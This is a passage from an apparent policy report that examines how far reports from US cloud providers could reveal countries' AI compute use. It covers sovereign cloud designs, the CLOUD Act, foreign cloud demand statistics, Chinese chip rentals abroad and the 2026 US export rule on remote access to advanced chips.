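The last three designs put a domestic organization in charge, so their hours belong in O and vL doesn't strictly apply. For those rows, the last column gives the fraction that a US company could report. All estimates in that column are inferred. They assume that a law makes US companies report whatever they and their subsidiaries know, and that European data rules stay as they are.

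| Design | Contract and bill | Customer identities | Usage data | Chips and updates | Likely vL, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local region | US company, often through a subsidiary | US company's shared account system | US company | US company supplies both | Near 1: the records are the same as for other regions |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary; separate billing system | Separate system in the EU | Staff in the EU; some system metrics go abroad | AWS develops the updates and supplies the chips (inferred) | Partial: Amazon owns the companies, but customer records may have to stay in the EU |
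| S3NS, Bleu; Delos Cloud (inferred) | Local company | Local company | Local company; the US company may learn a total (inferred) | Updates from Google or Microsoft; the local company buys the chips (inferred) | Near 0: the US company has no customer list |
| Disconnected installation | US company or reseller sells the system (inferred) | Customer or local operator (inferred) | Customer or local operator (inferred) | US company supplies the system and updates (inferred) | Near 0: the seller knows the equipment but not the use |
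| Domestic provider | Domestic company | Domestic company | Domestic company | Often Nvidia chips; software from several sources | Near 0: no US company is part of the rental |

The big drop in what inspectors would see comes between Amazon's German cloud and S3NS, where a company that the American supplier doesn't own handles the billing. Dependence on American technology is a poor guide to how much they would see, since US companies supply chips or software in every row of the table.

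### The CLOUD Act and Microsoft's testimony

Many buyers of sovereign cloud services worry about the US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of March 2018. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. AWS points out that the law also applies to companies headquartered elsewhere if they have operations or a legal presence in the US, so it may cover some European cloud providers.

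On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data from schools, town halls and other bodies that buy through UGAP, the state's central purchasing agency. Testifying under oath, Carniaux said he could not guarantee that this data would never go to American authorities without French approval, according to heise online's *Not sovereign* and PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that he acknowledged Microsoft would have to comply with a valid American order.

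The companies say they rarely or never hand over such data. De Bilbao testified in 2026 that Microsoft had never handed over data from European public administrations, and mentioned one case involving a private company in the previous three years. AWS says that since it began publishing the statistic in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government content stored outside the US.

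These figures concern content, so they show little about billing records. The CLOUD Act covers both. Under the older statute it amended, American investigators generally need a warrant for content, but they can get a customer's name, address, length of service and means of payment with a subpoena, which may not need a judge's approval. A detailed record of accelerator-hours might require a court order. Investigators can therefore get the information in a provider report more easily than the files that worried the senators.

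The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand particular records, such as those for the account of a suspect in a Lyon fraud investigation. It doesn't require Microsoft to send them a monthly list of all its French customers and the computing hours they use. Nor could the US government lawfully compile that list by subpoenaing records for every account without an investigation behind each request. An international inspector can't use the Act at all. The closest the US came to a standing duty to report customers was a requirement to report certain foreign AI training runs, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

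Surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is even less useful for this purpose. The section allows the US government to demand foreigners' communications for intelligence, mostly in secret. Google's representative told the French inquiry that American rules allow the company to publish the number of requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

The two issues are linked politically. A provider report would contain no files or prompts, but that may not reassure European customers who have just heard Microsoft's testimony. If American companies began sending customers' names and hours of use to the US government, some customers would probably move from Amazon's German cloud to S3NS or Cloud Temple. Concern about the CLOUD Act would then have reduced the visible share, even if no report was ever obtained under the act.

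S3NS's protection against American orders for data depends on who controls the company. In a 2022 written question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy warned that the CLOUD Act would apply if Google controlled S3NS in practice. Google now says it has only an observer's seat, without a vote or veto. If that is accurate, and Google doesn't have the customer records, an American order to Google would yield little.

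### How much AI compute these services have

AWS, Google and Thales describe these services without saying how many accelerators the services contain. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which Oracle runs, is an exception, with at least 4,000 GPUs announced. PREMI3NS offers Nvidia H100s, according to Cloud Landscape, but the number isn't public. When PREMI3NS received its French certification in December 2025, Thales still listed managed AI services as a future addition.

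The other evidence suggests the European services have modest amounts of AI compute. Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, testified in April 2026 that European public buyers typically sign contracts worth €100,000 to €1 million a year, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026). At an assumed €3 per accelerator-hour, €1 million buys about 333,000 hours, enough to run 38 accelerators all year. Most of these contracts probably include a lot of ordinary storage and office computing, so the real number of accelerators would be lower.

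A similar calculation gives a generous upper limit on how many accelerators three of Europe's main providers rent out. OVHcloud, the German company IONOS and Scaleway together have annual revenue of about €2.6 billion, according to consensusdrift, in *European Digital Sovereignty*. If they earned all of it by renting out accelerators at €3 an hour, they would have about 99,000 running around the clock, roughly as many as one planned EU gigafactory. But they also sell web hosting, storage and ordinary servers, which have been their main business for years.

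AWS plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud through 2040. At Amazon's expected 2026 rate of capital spending, about $200 billion a year, the company would spend that much in a little over two weeks. These figures don't give the number of GPUs, but sovereign clouds very likely have only a small fraction of the AI compute that American companies run in Europe.

The known customers are consistent with this. Cloud Temple's customers include France's defense procurement agency, central bank and emergency medical service, as well as the power company EDF. Thales uses S3NS for its own IT and sensitive engineering. Bleu was designed to sell Microsoft's office suite, Microsoft 365, as well as Microsoft's cloud infrastructure. A hospital that moves its email and patient records to such a service may spend a lot but use few accelerators.

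Cost is another obstacle to large AI jobs. According to Singapore's government, its small sovereign cloud costs two and a half times as much as its commercial one (Whyman 2025, *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*). AWS's much larger cloud for the US government typically costs at least 20 percent more than its ordinary regions. If the same premiums applied to accelerators, the $2.2 million month of computing in the Brazilian example would cost about $2.6 million at the AWS premium and $5.4 million at Singapore's. Whyman adds that the GPU shortage hits smaller cloud regions harder. The head of the French provider NumSpot also described AI processors as extremely scarce.

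Sovereign clouds seem to have moved mostly ordinary computing so far, with little effect on the visible share of AI compute. Without GPU counts, this is an inference from spending, customers and product lists. The pattern could change, because AWS's sovereign cloud already sells AI services, anyone may open an account, and nothing in its design limits it to government work.

### Whether sovereign AI needs a sovereign cloud

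In a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Whyman argues that governments can have sovereign AI without paying for sovereign infrastructure. Whyman distinguishes the model and its training data, which reflect a country's language and values, from the servers underneath, which are much the same everywhere. A government can therefore train its own model in a commercial cloud, protect it with encryption and access controls, and spend its money on data and expertise. Singapore launched its SEA-LION models, built for Southeast Asian languages, with a budget of only $52 million.

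Another of Whyman's examples is the UAE's Falcon models. The government-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi said in 2023 that it had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once and about 7 million GPU-hours in total. A full report from Amazon would have included all those hours, even though Falcon is a national model. If most governments trained their models on foreign clouds, sovereign AI could raise the number of reported hours.

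Sébastien Lescop, the head of Cloud Temple, told the French inquiry that there would be no sovereign AI without a trusted cloud. He argued that a country hosting its models on infrastructure it doesn't control hands over both its data and its capacity to innovate. Lescop's company sells such a cloud, but independent researchers share part of his concern. The Dutch institute Clingendael argues that American "sovereign" products don't resolve Europe's worries about confidentiality and continuity of service. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on a buyer's guide that graded 40 offerings from seven hyperscalers and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

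Governments' fears of a cutoff grew in May 2025, when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. The Dutch parliament had already called for a national cloud in March, and in April 2026 the French government launched a plan requiring every ministry to prepare a strategy for reducing its dependence on non-European technology. The French inquiry's final report in July 2026 described France as "vassalized" by American technology companies, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

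Whyman's case seems stronger for training a model than for running it. A government that trains a model in an American cloud can keep a copy at home, so if the US later cut off access, the government would lose computing power but not the model. A hospital or tax office that runs the model in that cloud every day would need replacement machines at once, and its daily use would involve confidential records. A government could reasonably rent from AWS for training and from a domestic company for daily use.

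Some French providers already recommend such a split. Philippe Miltin, who heads Outscale, the cloud business of the software company Dassault Systèmes, told the inquiry that customers should put sensitive data and critical work on sovereign services but could still use hyperscalers for the rest. Foreign companies could then report a large training run on public text, but the confidential daily use that follows, perhaps for years, would appear only in domestic records.

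## Foreign demand for US cloud capacity, 2024 to 2026

Most figures for American cloud companies' foreign sales grew through 2025. Those sales should have slowed or fallen if large numbers of customers abroad were moving their computing to providers in their own countries. But the figures are in dollars rather than accelerator-hours, and none of them isolates AI compute, so rising sales of storage and office software could have offset a loss of AI rentals.

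### Exports and sales through foreign subsidiaries

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US government's economic statistics agency, records sales of services to foreigners in two series. It counts a sale as an export when a customer abroad pays a company in the United States, and as a sale through an affiliate when the customer pays that company's foreign subsidiary.

The Brazilian firm might move its month of computing, which costs $2.2 million, from Virginia to a data center in São Paulo. If the US company's subsidiary owns that data center and sells the computing, affiliate sales rise by $2.2 million. Exports fall by nearly as much, because only the subsidiary's payments to its parent for software and support still count as exports. Exports can therefore look weak even when the American company has lost no customers.

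BEA's annual tables have a line for cloud computing and data storage, but its quarterly figures give only the wider category of telecommunications, computer and information services. FRED's *Exports of Services*, from the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has that category through the end of 2025:

| Year | US exports in the category | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $71.4 billion | |
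| 2023 | $78.5 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | $90.8 billion | 16% |
| 2025 | $102.3 billion | 13% |

The last quarter of 2025 was the strongest, 20 percent above the same quarter of 2024. For comparison, US exports of all commercial services grew by 10.8 percent in 2024, according to the US International Trade Commission's *U.S. Cross-Border Services Trade*.

Cloud computing is a minor part of the category. In 2020, exports of cloud and "other" computer services together came to $15.1 billion, about a quarter of the total, according to USITC's *Recent Trends in U.S. Services Trade* (2022). Most of the rest was software, telecommunications and information services. Cloud exports could in principle have fallen in 2025 while the category grew 13 percent, but only if software and the other services grew faster than that.

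In 2019, foreign affiliates of US companies supplied $127.2 billion of computer services, about ten times that year's exports. The published total is an undercount because it leaves out data processing and hosting, the industry closest to cloud computing.

There are no official figures on affiliate sales for the years after 2023. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Services* (2025) reports growth of 5 percent in 2023 for services of every kind. According to USITC, the Bureau classifies exports by type of service but affiliate sales by the subsidiary's main industry. If a subsidiary sells mostly groceries and some cloud computing, its cloud revenue is counted under retail.

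The two series also don't correspond to A, the compute that customers rent abroad, and L, the foreign-run compute at home. A German customer of AWS pays a company in Luxembourg whether the chips are in Frankfurt (L) or Virginia (A), so both rentals are first counted as affiliate sales.

### Revenue outside the United States

The companies' annual reports combine direct sales with sales through subsidiaries, so a new local data center doesn't distort the figures. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

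| Company | Foreign revenue, 2023 | Foreign revenue, 2024 | Foreign growth | Home growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $105.2 billion | $120.4 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Alphabet | $160.9 billion | $179.4 billion | 11% | 17% |
| Amazon | $179.1 billion | $199.9 billion | 12% | 11% |
| Oracle (outside the Americas) | $18.7 billion | $19.8 billion | 6% | 6% |

Microsoft's foreign revenue grew by another 14 percent in fiscal 2025, to $137.2 billion. Over the two years it rose by $32 billion, but its share of total revenue slipped from 49.6 to 48.7 percent because American sales grew faster. Microsoft counts some sales to multinationals and computer makers as American because it can't tell where the revenue comes from.

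These figures are a poor guide to foreign cloud demand. Most of Amazon's foreign revenue comes from its online shops and most of Alphabet's from advertising, while Microsoft's includes Office, Windows and games. In 2025, AWS revenue grew 20 percent to $128.7 billion and Google Cloud revenue grew 36 percent to $58.7 billion, but neither company breaks down these totals by the customer's country.

Price changes also affect how much computing a given amount of revenue represents. AWS cut the price of some Nvidia GPU rentals by up to 45 percent in June 2025. A customer that spends 13 percent more on chips that cost 20 percent less per hour gets 41 percent more hours. In January 2026, AWS raised the price of some reserved blocks of H200 chips by about 15 percent, so part of any revenue growth in 2026 may come from higher prices.

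The companies' accounts also can't show a country's visible share, because they leave out the computing that domestic organizations run.

### The European cloud market

Synergy Research Group's data comes closer to measuring foreign demand because it compares foreign and domestic sellers in one market. European providers' share of the European cloud market stopped falling in 2022 and has stayed near 15 percent, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70 percent (*European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%*, 2025).

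Volume can change greatly while a share stays constant. The European market grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. That implies that European providers' sales rose from about €3 billion to €9 billion, and foreign providers' sales from about €7 billion to €52 billion. The foreign providers, mostly American, gained roughly seven times as much revenue as the European ones.

American providers' 70 percent share of the €61 billion European cloud market is about €43 billion, or $49 billion. US exports of cloud and other computer services worldwide were only $15.1 billion in 2020. They have surely grown since, but very likely most American cloud sales in Europe go through subsidiaries and are not counted as cloud exports.

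Synergy has revised its figures over the years, so points from different releases don't make a reliable series:

| Release | European providers, 2017 | European providers, latest | Three US companies, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2021 | 27% | "well under 16%" | 69% |
| Undated, between the other two | 27% | 13% | 72% |
| July 2025 | 29% | 15% | 70% |

The first row comes from Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* and the second from TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players*. The 2025 release, which recalculates the earlier years, shows no recovery by European companies, although the table, read from top to bottom, suggests that they regained two percentage points of market share from American companies. Two points would be about €1.2 billion a year, far more than any publicly known customer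 has moved.

The three American companies' share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure rose slightly, from 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. The quarterly market grew from $68 billion to $107 billion over those two years, so their combined sales rose by about 60 percent. However, American customers are a large part of that market and may account for most of the increase.

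Synergy counts spending on cloud services, so its total excludes supercomputers that European research centers run themselves. JUPITER could double in size, for example, without changing the 15 percent share. The share is good evidence that European customers haven't switched cloud providers in large numbers, but it doesn't measure how much public machines are replacing cloud services.

### Japan's payments abroad

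Japan publishes a "digital deficit", the amount by which its payments to foreign companies for digital services exceed what it earns from them. The Japan Times (2024) reported a deficit of ¥5.5 trillion for 2023, and The Japan Times (2025) reported a record ¥6.65 trillion for 2024, more than three times the 2014 level. A slightly different count by the Kyodo news agency, carried by Gulf Today (2025), put the 2024 deficit at ¥6.46 trillion, up from ¥2.02 trillion ten years earlier. *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, a Nippon.com article, cites an official forecast of more than ¥6 trillion for 2025.

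A deficit is an imperfect measure of demand because it shrinks when Japan sells more anime abroad. Gross payments are a better measure, and they exceeded ¥10 trillion in 2025, according to the same article. But they cover Windows licenses, streaming music, Google advertising and ChatGPT subscriptions as well as cloud services. By the article's calculation, 30 million new subscribers to foreign AI services at ¥3,000 a month would add more than ¥1 trillion a year to these payments, though none of them would be renting an accelerator.

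The weak yen also inflates the series. Japan's imports of telecommunications, computer and information services have risen in yen since 2021 but stayed flat in dollars, according to METI, the economy ministry. The dollar averaged about ¥110 in 2021 and about ¥151 in 2024, so a cloud contract priced at $100 went from ¥11,000 to ¥15,100 with no increase in use.

METI's finding is the best evidence in these statistics against a general boom in foreign demand, but it doesn't establish that Japanese customers' purchases from American companies stopped growing. AWS is investing heavily in Japan, and most of what customers pay a local subsidiary for local machines isn't counted as an import. Imports would be flat if Japan's A had stalled while its L grew, but they could also be flat because of a real slowdown, and the trade figures can't distinguish between the two.

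### Order backlogs and lost customers

American providers have had more orders for AI compute than they could fill. Their backlogs, the value of signed contracts for services they haven't yet delivered, reached about $1.6 trillion around the end of 2025:

| Company | Backlog | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (commercial contracts) | $625 billion | December 2025 |
| Oracle | $523 billion | November 2025 |
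| AWS | $244 billion | December 2025 |
| Google Cloud | $240 billion | December 2025 |

OpenAI, a US company, accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog, or some $280 billion, and is also Oracle's largest known customer for future capacity. Microsoft and Oracle don't report how much of the rest of their backlogs comes from abroad, so the totals shouldn't be treated as foreign demand.

A long queue can also hide lost customers. Suppose a provider has 100 units of compute to rent and orders for 140, of which 60 come from abroad. If foreign customers cancel 15 units to move to domestic providers, the provider still has orders for 125 and rents out all 100, so its revenue doesn't fall. Its foreign revenue may not fall either, if other foreign customers were waiting for the chips. Strong sales in 2025 therefore don't rule out that some foreign customers had begun to leave. A loss of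 foreign demand might first shorten the queue, which outsiders can't see by country.

Shortages can also push customers away, for reasons unrelated to sovereignty. A Dutch startup that can't get 500 chips from Microsoft may rent them from a neocloud instead. A US reporting rule could still cover the hours it rents if the neocloud is American, but those hours move to O if the neocloud is Dutch.

### Why most customers stay

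Few customers change cloud providers. The UK's competition regulator found that fewer than 1 percent of customers in the British cloud market did so each year. Engineers build their software around one provider's databases and security tools, and rebuilding that software for another provider takes time. Providers have also charged customers for moving data out. From January 12, 2027, the EU's Data Act will abolish charges for switching, which removes one obstacle, though probably not the largest.

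The size of US providers is another reason for foreign demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run more than 140 hyperscale data centers in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf* concludes that European providers are unlikely to gain market share and will have to settle for a sovereign niche. A big provider can spread the cost of software and support over more customers and buy chips in larger quantities. The price premiums that Whyman found for small sovereign clouds in Singapore and the US suggest how much more a customer may pay to use a smaller provider.

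For AI work, customers also want the newest chips, which tend to reach US cloud regions first, and the best models. Anthropic's Claude models are available through AWS, Google and Microsoft, and Google sells its Gemini models through its own cloud. A domestic provider can offer open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, but usually not the leading closed ones. A bank that wants to use Claude where its data is stored therefore has a good reason to keep that data with an American company.

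Japanese exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan* similarly called imported digital services critical to their competitiveness. The survey covered digital services in general, and its respondents were firms that use them, so it is better evidence of dependence than of satisfaction.

### What Carnegie's cost model finds

Customers' choices also depend on where providers find it worthwhile to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the finances of the same hypothetical data center in each of ten countries. The data center draws 100 megawatts, contains Nvidia GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that funds it with its own cash. The model covers construction, equipment, power, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus the value of the business at the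 end.

The United Arab Emirates came first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the same site in the US. The US was second, Finland, Canada and India were close behind, and Germany was last. Most of the difference comes from how soon the chips start earning money. The time from approval to first operation is an estimated 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the US, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The US figure assumes a favorable state such as Texas.

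The model puts the value of the American site at roughly $10 billion and estimates how much various changes would add or subtract:

| Change | Effect on the site's value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | −$877 million |
| Opening a year late | −$543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | −$441 million |
| No state tax incentives | −$338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to the buyer | −$172 million |
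| 5 percent more revenue | about +$850 million |

Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of a data center's initial cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so differences in land and labor costs have a limited effect on the total. India's cheap construction doesn't make up for its slower schedules.

The last row of the table matters most for provider reports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that demand affects returns more than location does. A 5 percent gain in revenue is worth almost as much as an 18-month delay costs, which is the gap between the US and Germany. If a processing duty or a large public contract brought a German site 5 percent more revenue, a hyperscaler could recover most of what it loses by waiting for the German grid. This is approximate, since the dollar figures are for the US site and German electricity costs more. Sovereignty rules that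 allow foreign operators could therefore draw American data centers to Germany, which would move hours from A to L.

The model offers little reason for optimism about domestic providers. A German company waits in the same queue for a grid connection as Microsoft, and it is more likely to need loans. The paper points out that interest accrues during a delay and that financing can fall through. A German customer that needs 1,000 chips next spring will have to rent from an existing site, quite possibly in another country.

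Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private and the results depend on contestable assumptions, including a starting price of $10 per GB200-hour with the chips in use 70 percent of the time. The ranking also leaves out the war with Iran. With a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the US. In a longer war, it drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind. The model estimates what a data center is worth to its owner, not what its customers pay, so it is more useful for explaining where companies want to build than why customers choose them.

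### Customers who have left

Some public bodies and companies have left American providers or committed to doing so. The best-documented cases differ greatly in size and in how far they have got:

| Customer | What it is replacing | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein, a German state | Microsoft email and office software | Over 40,000 mailboxes | Email move finished in October 2025 |
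| Austrian armed forces | Microsoft Office | About 16,000 workstations | Finished in 2025 |
| City of Lyon | Microsoft office software and databases | Nearly 10,000 employees | Announced in June 2025, gradual |
| International Criminal Court | Microsoft workplace software | About 1,800 workstations | Decision reported in October 2025 |
| Airbus | Hosting of core business systems | Over €50 million, for up to ten years | Preparing a tender in December 2025 |
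| Mistral AI, a French AI developer | Part of its rented AI compute, possibly | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips | Financing announced in March 2026 |

The first four are about email and office software, which need few accelerators. The Austrian soldiers' copies of Microsoft Office ran on their own computers, so that move barely reduced data center use. Schleswig-Holstein expected to save about €15 million a year in license fees, which is around 0.02 percent of the European cloud market, and most of those fees were not for cloud computing.

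Airbus's contract would take cloud business from whichever companies now host the systems it covers, but €50 million over ten years is €5 million a year. If Airbus spent all of it on accelerators at €3 an hour each, it could keep about 190 running around the clock. In practice, most of the money would go to ordinary servers for design, production and customer data.

Mistral is the only case on the list that involves a large amount of AI computing. At full use, its 13,800 chips supply about 9.9 million accelerator-hours a month. In less than two months, they would supply more than Airbus's €50 million could buy in ten years. Mistral has rented from foreign companies, including the American neocloud CoreWeave, so some of these hours may replace rentals that an American provider could have reported. Others will be new, because Mistral's needs are growing and it also sells computing to its own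 customers. As with SK Telecom's model, the purchase adds to O but doesn't by itself show that A or L fell.

Other customers have moved to US cloud services. In autumn 2025, months after the Dutch parliament called for a national cloud, the government told it that the tax and customs services would switch to Microsoft 365 because there was no adequate European alternative.

The departures so far are tiny compared with the intentions in the Gartner survey, in which 61 percent of chief information officers planned to shift toward local providers. If companies that account for 61 percent of the market's spending moved a tenth of their own spending to European providers, those providers' share would rise by about six points, to 21 percent. Synergy's figures show no such rise, but its 15 percent share for European providers dates from July 2025, before Gartner published the survey, and the three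 to four years that McKinsey allows for a migration are far from over. Signed contracts for accelerators at domestic providers would be a better early sign if they gave the number of chips and the previous provider, but few customers publish either.

### The Anthropic withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The withdrawal gave customers an example of what European officials had been warning about, that a US order can take away a service a business relies on.

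No trade or revenue series measures the order's effect on foreign demand. Every move in the table of departures began before June 12, so none can be a reaction to the order. Quarterly accounts would be unlikely to show the effect, because a French company that lost access to one Claude model could switch to an older one, or to a competitor's, without leaving its American cloud, and the cloud company would keep most of the revenue.

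The order applied to models but not to rented chips, so a firm running its own software on accelerators in Virginia could carry on as before. A cautious buyer might keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one on domestic machines, while still using the American service every day. This would add some capacity to O but take few hours from A or L unless the American service failed again.

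## Rentals through third countries, resellers and model services

In November 2026 the US extended its export controls to some rented chips, mainly to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia hardware in other countries. Much of that business never went through an American cloud company, so reports from American providers would not have included it even before the rule. American companies also rent computing power from foreign ones, and many customers get their AI computing from a reseller or buy a model's answers without renting any chips.

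### Chinese companies renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that US export controls kept it from buying, as an export-control researcher explained to CNBC in August. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that interview.

Reporters have identified several such rentals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had installed in Jakarta. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, had secured the use of most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips from Datasection, a Japanese company with a data center in Osaka. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell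 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm.

If all three deals went ahead in full, they would provide about 53,000 chips, or 38 million accelerator-hours a month. Those chips would have roughly the computing speed of 130,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025, so the deals alone would add around 7 percent to that total.

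The true total is surely higher, but how much higher is hard to say. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion on AI infrastructure outside China that year, which ByteDance disputed. That much money could have rented about 260,000 accelerators for a year at $3 an hour each. In August 2026, the research firm DC Byte counted two data centers of at least 100 megawatts operating in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and 31 planned. Many of the planned ones may never open, and Chinese companies won't be the only tenants.

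Some Chinese rentals do go through American companies. In 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States, and Oracle would have held the account and billed for the rental. For the rentals in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia, the companies that have the customer's name on record are Indonesian, Japanese and Southeast Asian. The hours rented through these companies belong in China's A, the compute its customers rent abroad, but a scheme limited to American companies would give them a vA of zero.

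### American companies renting from foreign ones

Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to rent about 200,000 GB300 chips from Nscale, a British neocloud. More than half were to be in Texas and the other 88,000 or so in Norway, Britain and Portugal. A month earlier it had signed a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, for computing power in New Jersey. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans a 500-megawatt data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

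| User | Chips or size | Site | Company renting them out | Would a US company's report include the hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | About 2,300 | Jakarta | Indosat | No |
| Tencent | Most of about 15,000 | Osaka | Datasection | No |
| ByteDance | About 36,000, planned | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | No |
| Microsoft | About 88,000, planned | Norway, Britain, Portugal | Nscale | Only hours that Microsoft rents on to others |
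| Microsoft | $17.4 billion contract | New Jersey | Nebius | Only hours that Microsoft rents on to others |
| xAI | 500 megawatts, planned | Saudi Arabia | Humain | No |

If Microsoft trains its own model on the chips it rents from Nscale in Norway, the hours count as American use, and only Nscale could report them. If Microsoft instead rents those chips to a Norwegian bank, the hours count as Norwegian use, and Microsoft's report would include the bank's name.

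Inspectors who had reports only from American companies could therefore test other countries' declarations much better than America's. To test America's declaration, they would need Britain, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia to impose the same reporting duty on Nscale, Nebius and Humain. Other governments may want that anyway before they accept a scheme built on American records.

In late 2025, Microsoft planned to add 200 megawatts of data center capacity in the UAE through Khazna, a subsidiary of G42. Khazna would supply the building and Microsoft would run the cloud, so Microsoft would still know who the customers are.

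### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that its export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. It took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant shipping hardware or handing over software or controlled technology. The rules therefore did not cover a Chinese engineer's use of a server in Malaysia if the engineer could not download any of its software.

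The Bureau narrowed this position in May 2025. It warned that a license might be needed when a supplier knew that a cloud company would train AI models that Chinese customers would use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

The new rule goes much further. In Wiley's reading, it greatly narrows the old exception without entirely ending it. The license requirement applies to moving the chips or changing their use, and logging in remotely is still not an export. Some summaries overstate the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), for example, describes remote access to powerful chips as now an export.

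### The license duty for data centers

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the chips will go to a data center that serves companies from listed countries, and if those companies get a "significant" amount of compute, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

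The listed countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would count. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers direct and indirect access, wherever the data center is. It requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the duty by choosing not to ask.

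The duty to get a license can also arise long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 accelerators to serve local banks, loses those customers, and offers the chips to Tencent. That change of use needs a license, and the data center's owner or operator may have to get it even if it had no part in the original export. The duty also applies if the chips are put into a server made outside the US.

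A data center that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it keeps serving them without one, it will "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will judge applications case by case.

Large operators can't stay under the threshold just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

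Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person, are exempt. This exemption may be difficult to enforce because ByteDance and Alibaba both run recommender systems and develop large language models, and a cloud provider normally can't see which of the two a customer is using its chips for.

The license requirement doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, because using them there involves no export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the US and use them from abroad. Unless the government closes that route too, the rule could push some Chinese rentals from Malaysia to American sites. An American company might well have the records there.

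### The threshold in chips

Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and a chip's TPP is the highest value across them. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 therefore equals about 760 H100s.

| Nvidia chip | Operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
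| GB200 | 10,000 trillion at 4 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so two racks are under the threshold and three are over it. INF Tech's 2,300 GB200 chips in Jakarta come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. The Brazilian firm in the running example rents 1,000 chips rated at 16,000 TPP each, or 16 million TPP in total. If a Chinese company owned the firm, the company renting it the chips would need a license.

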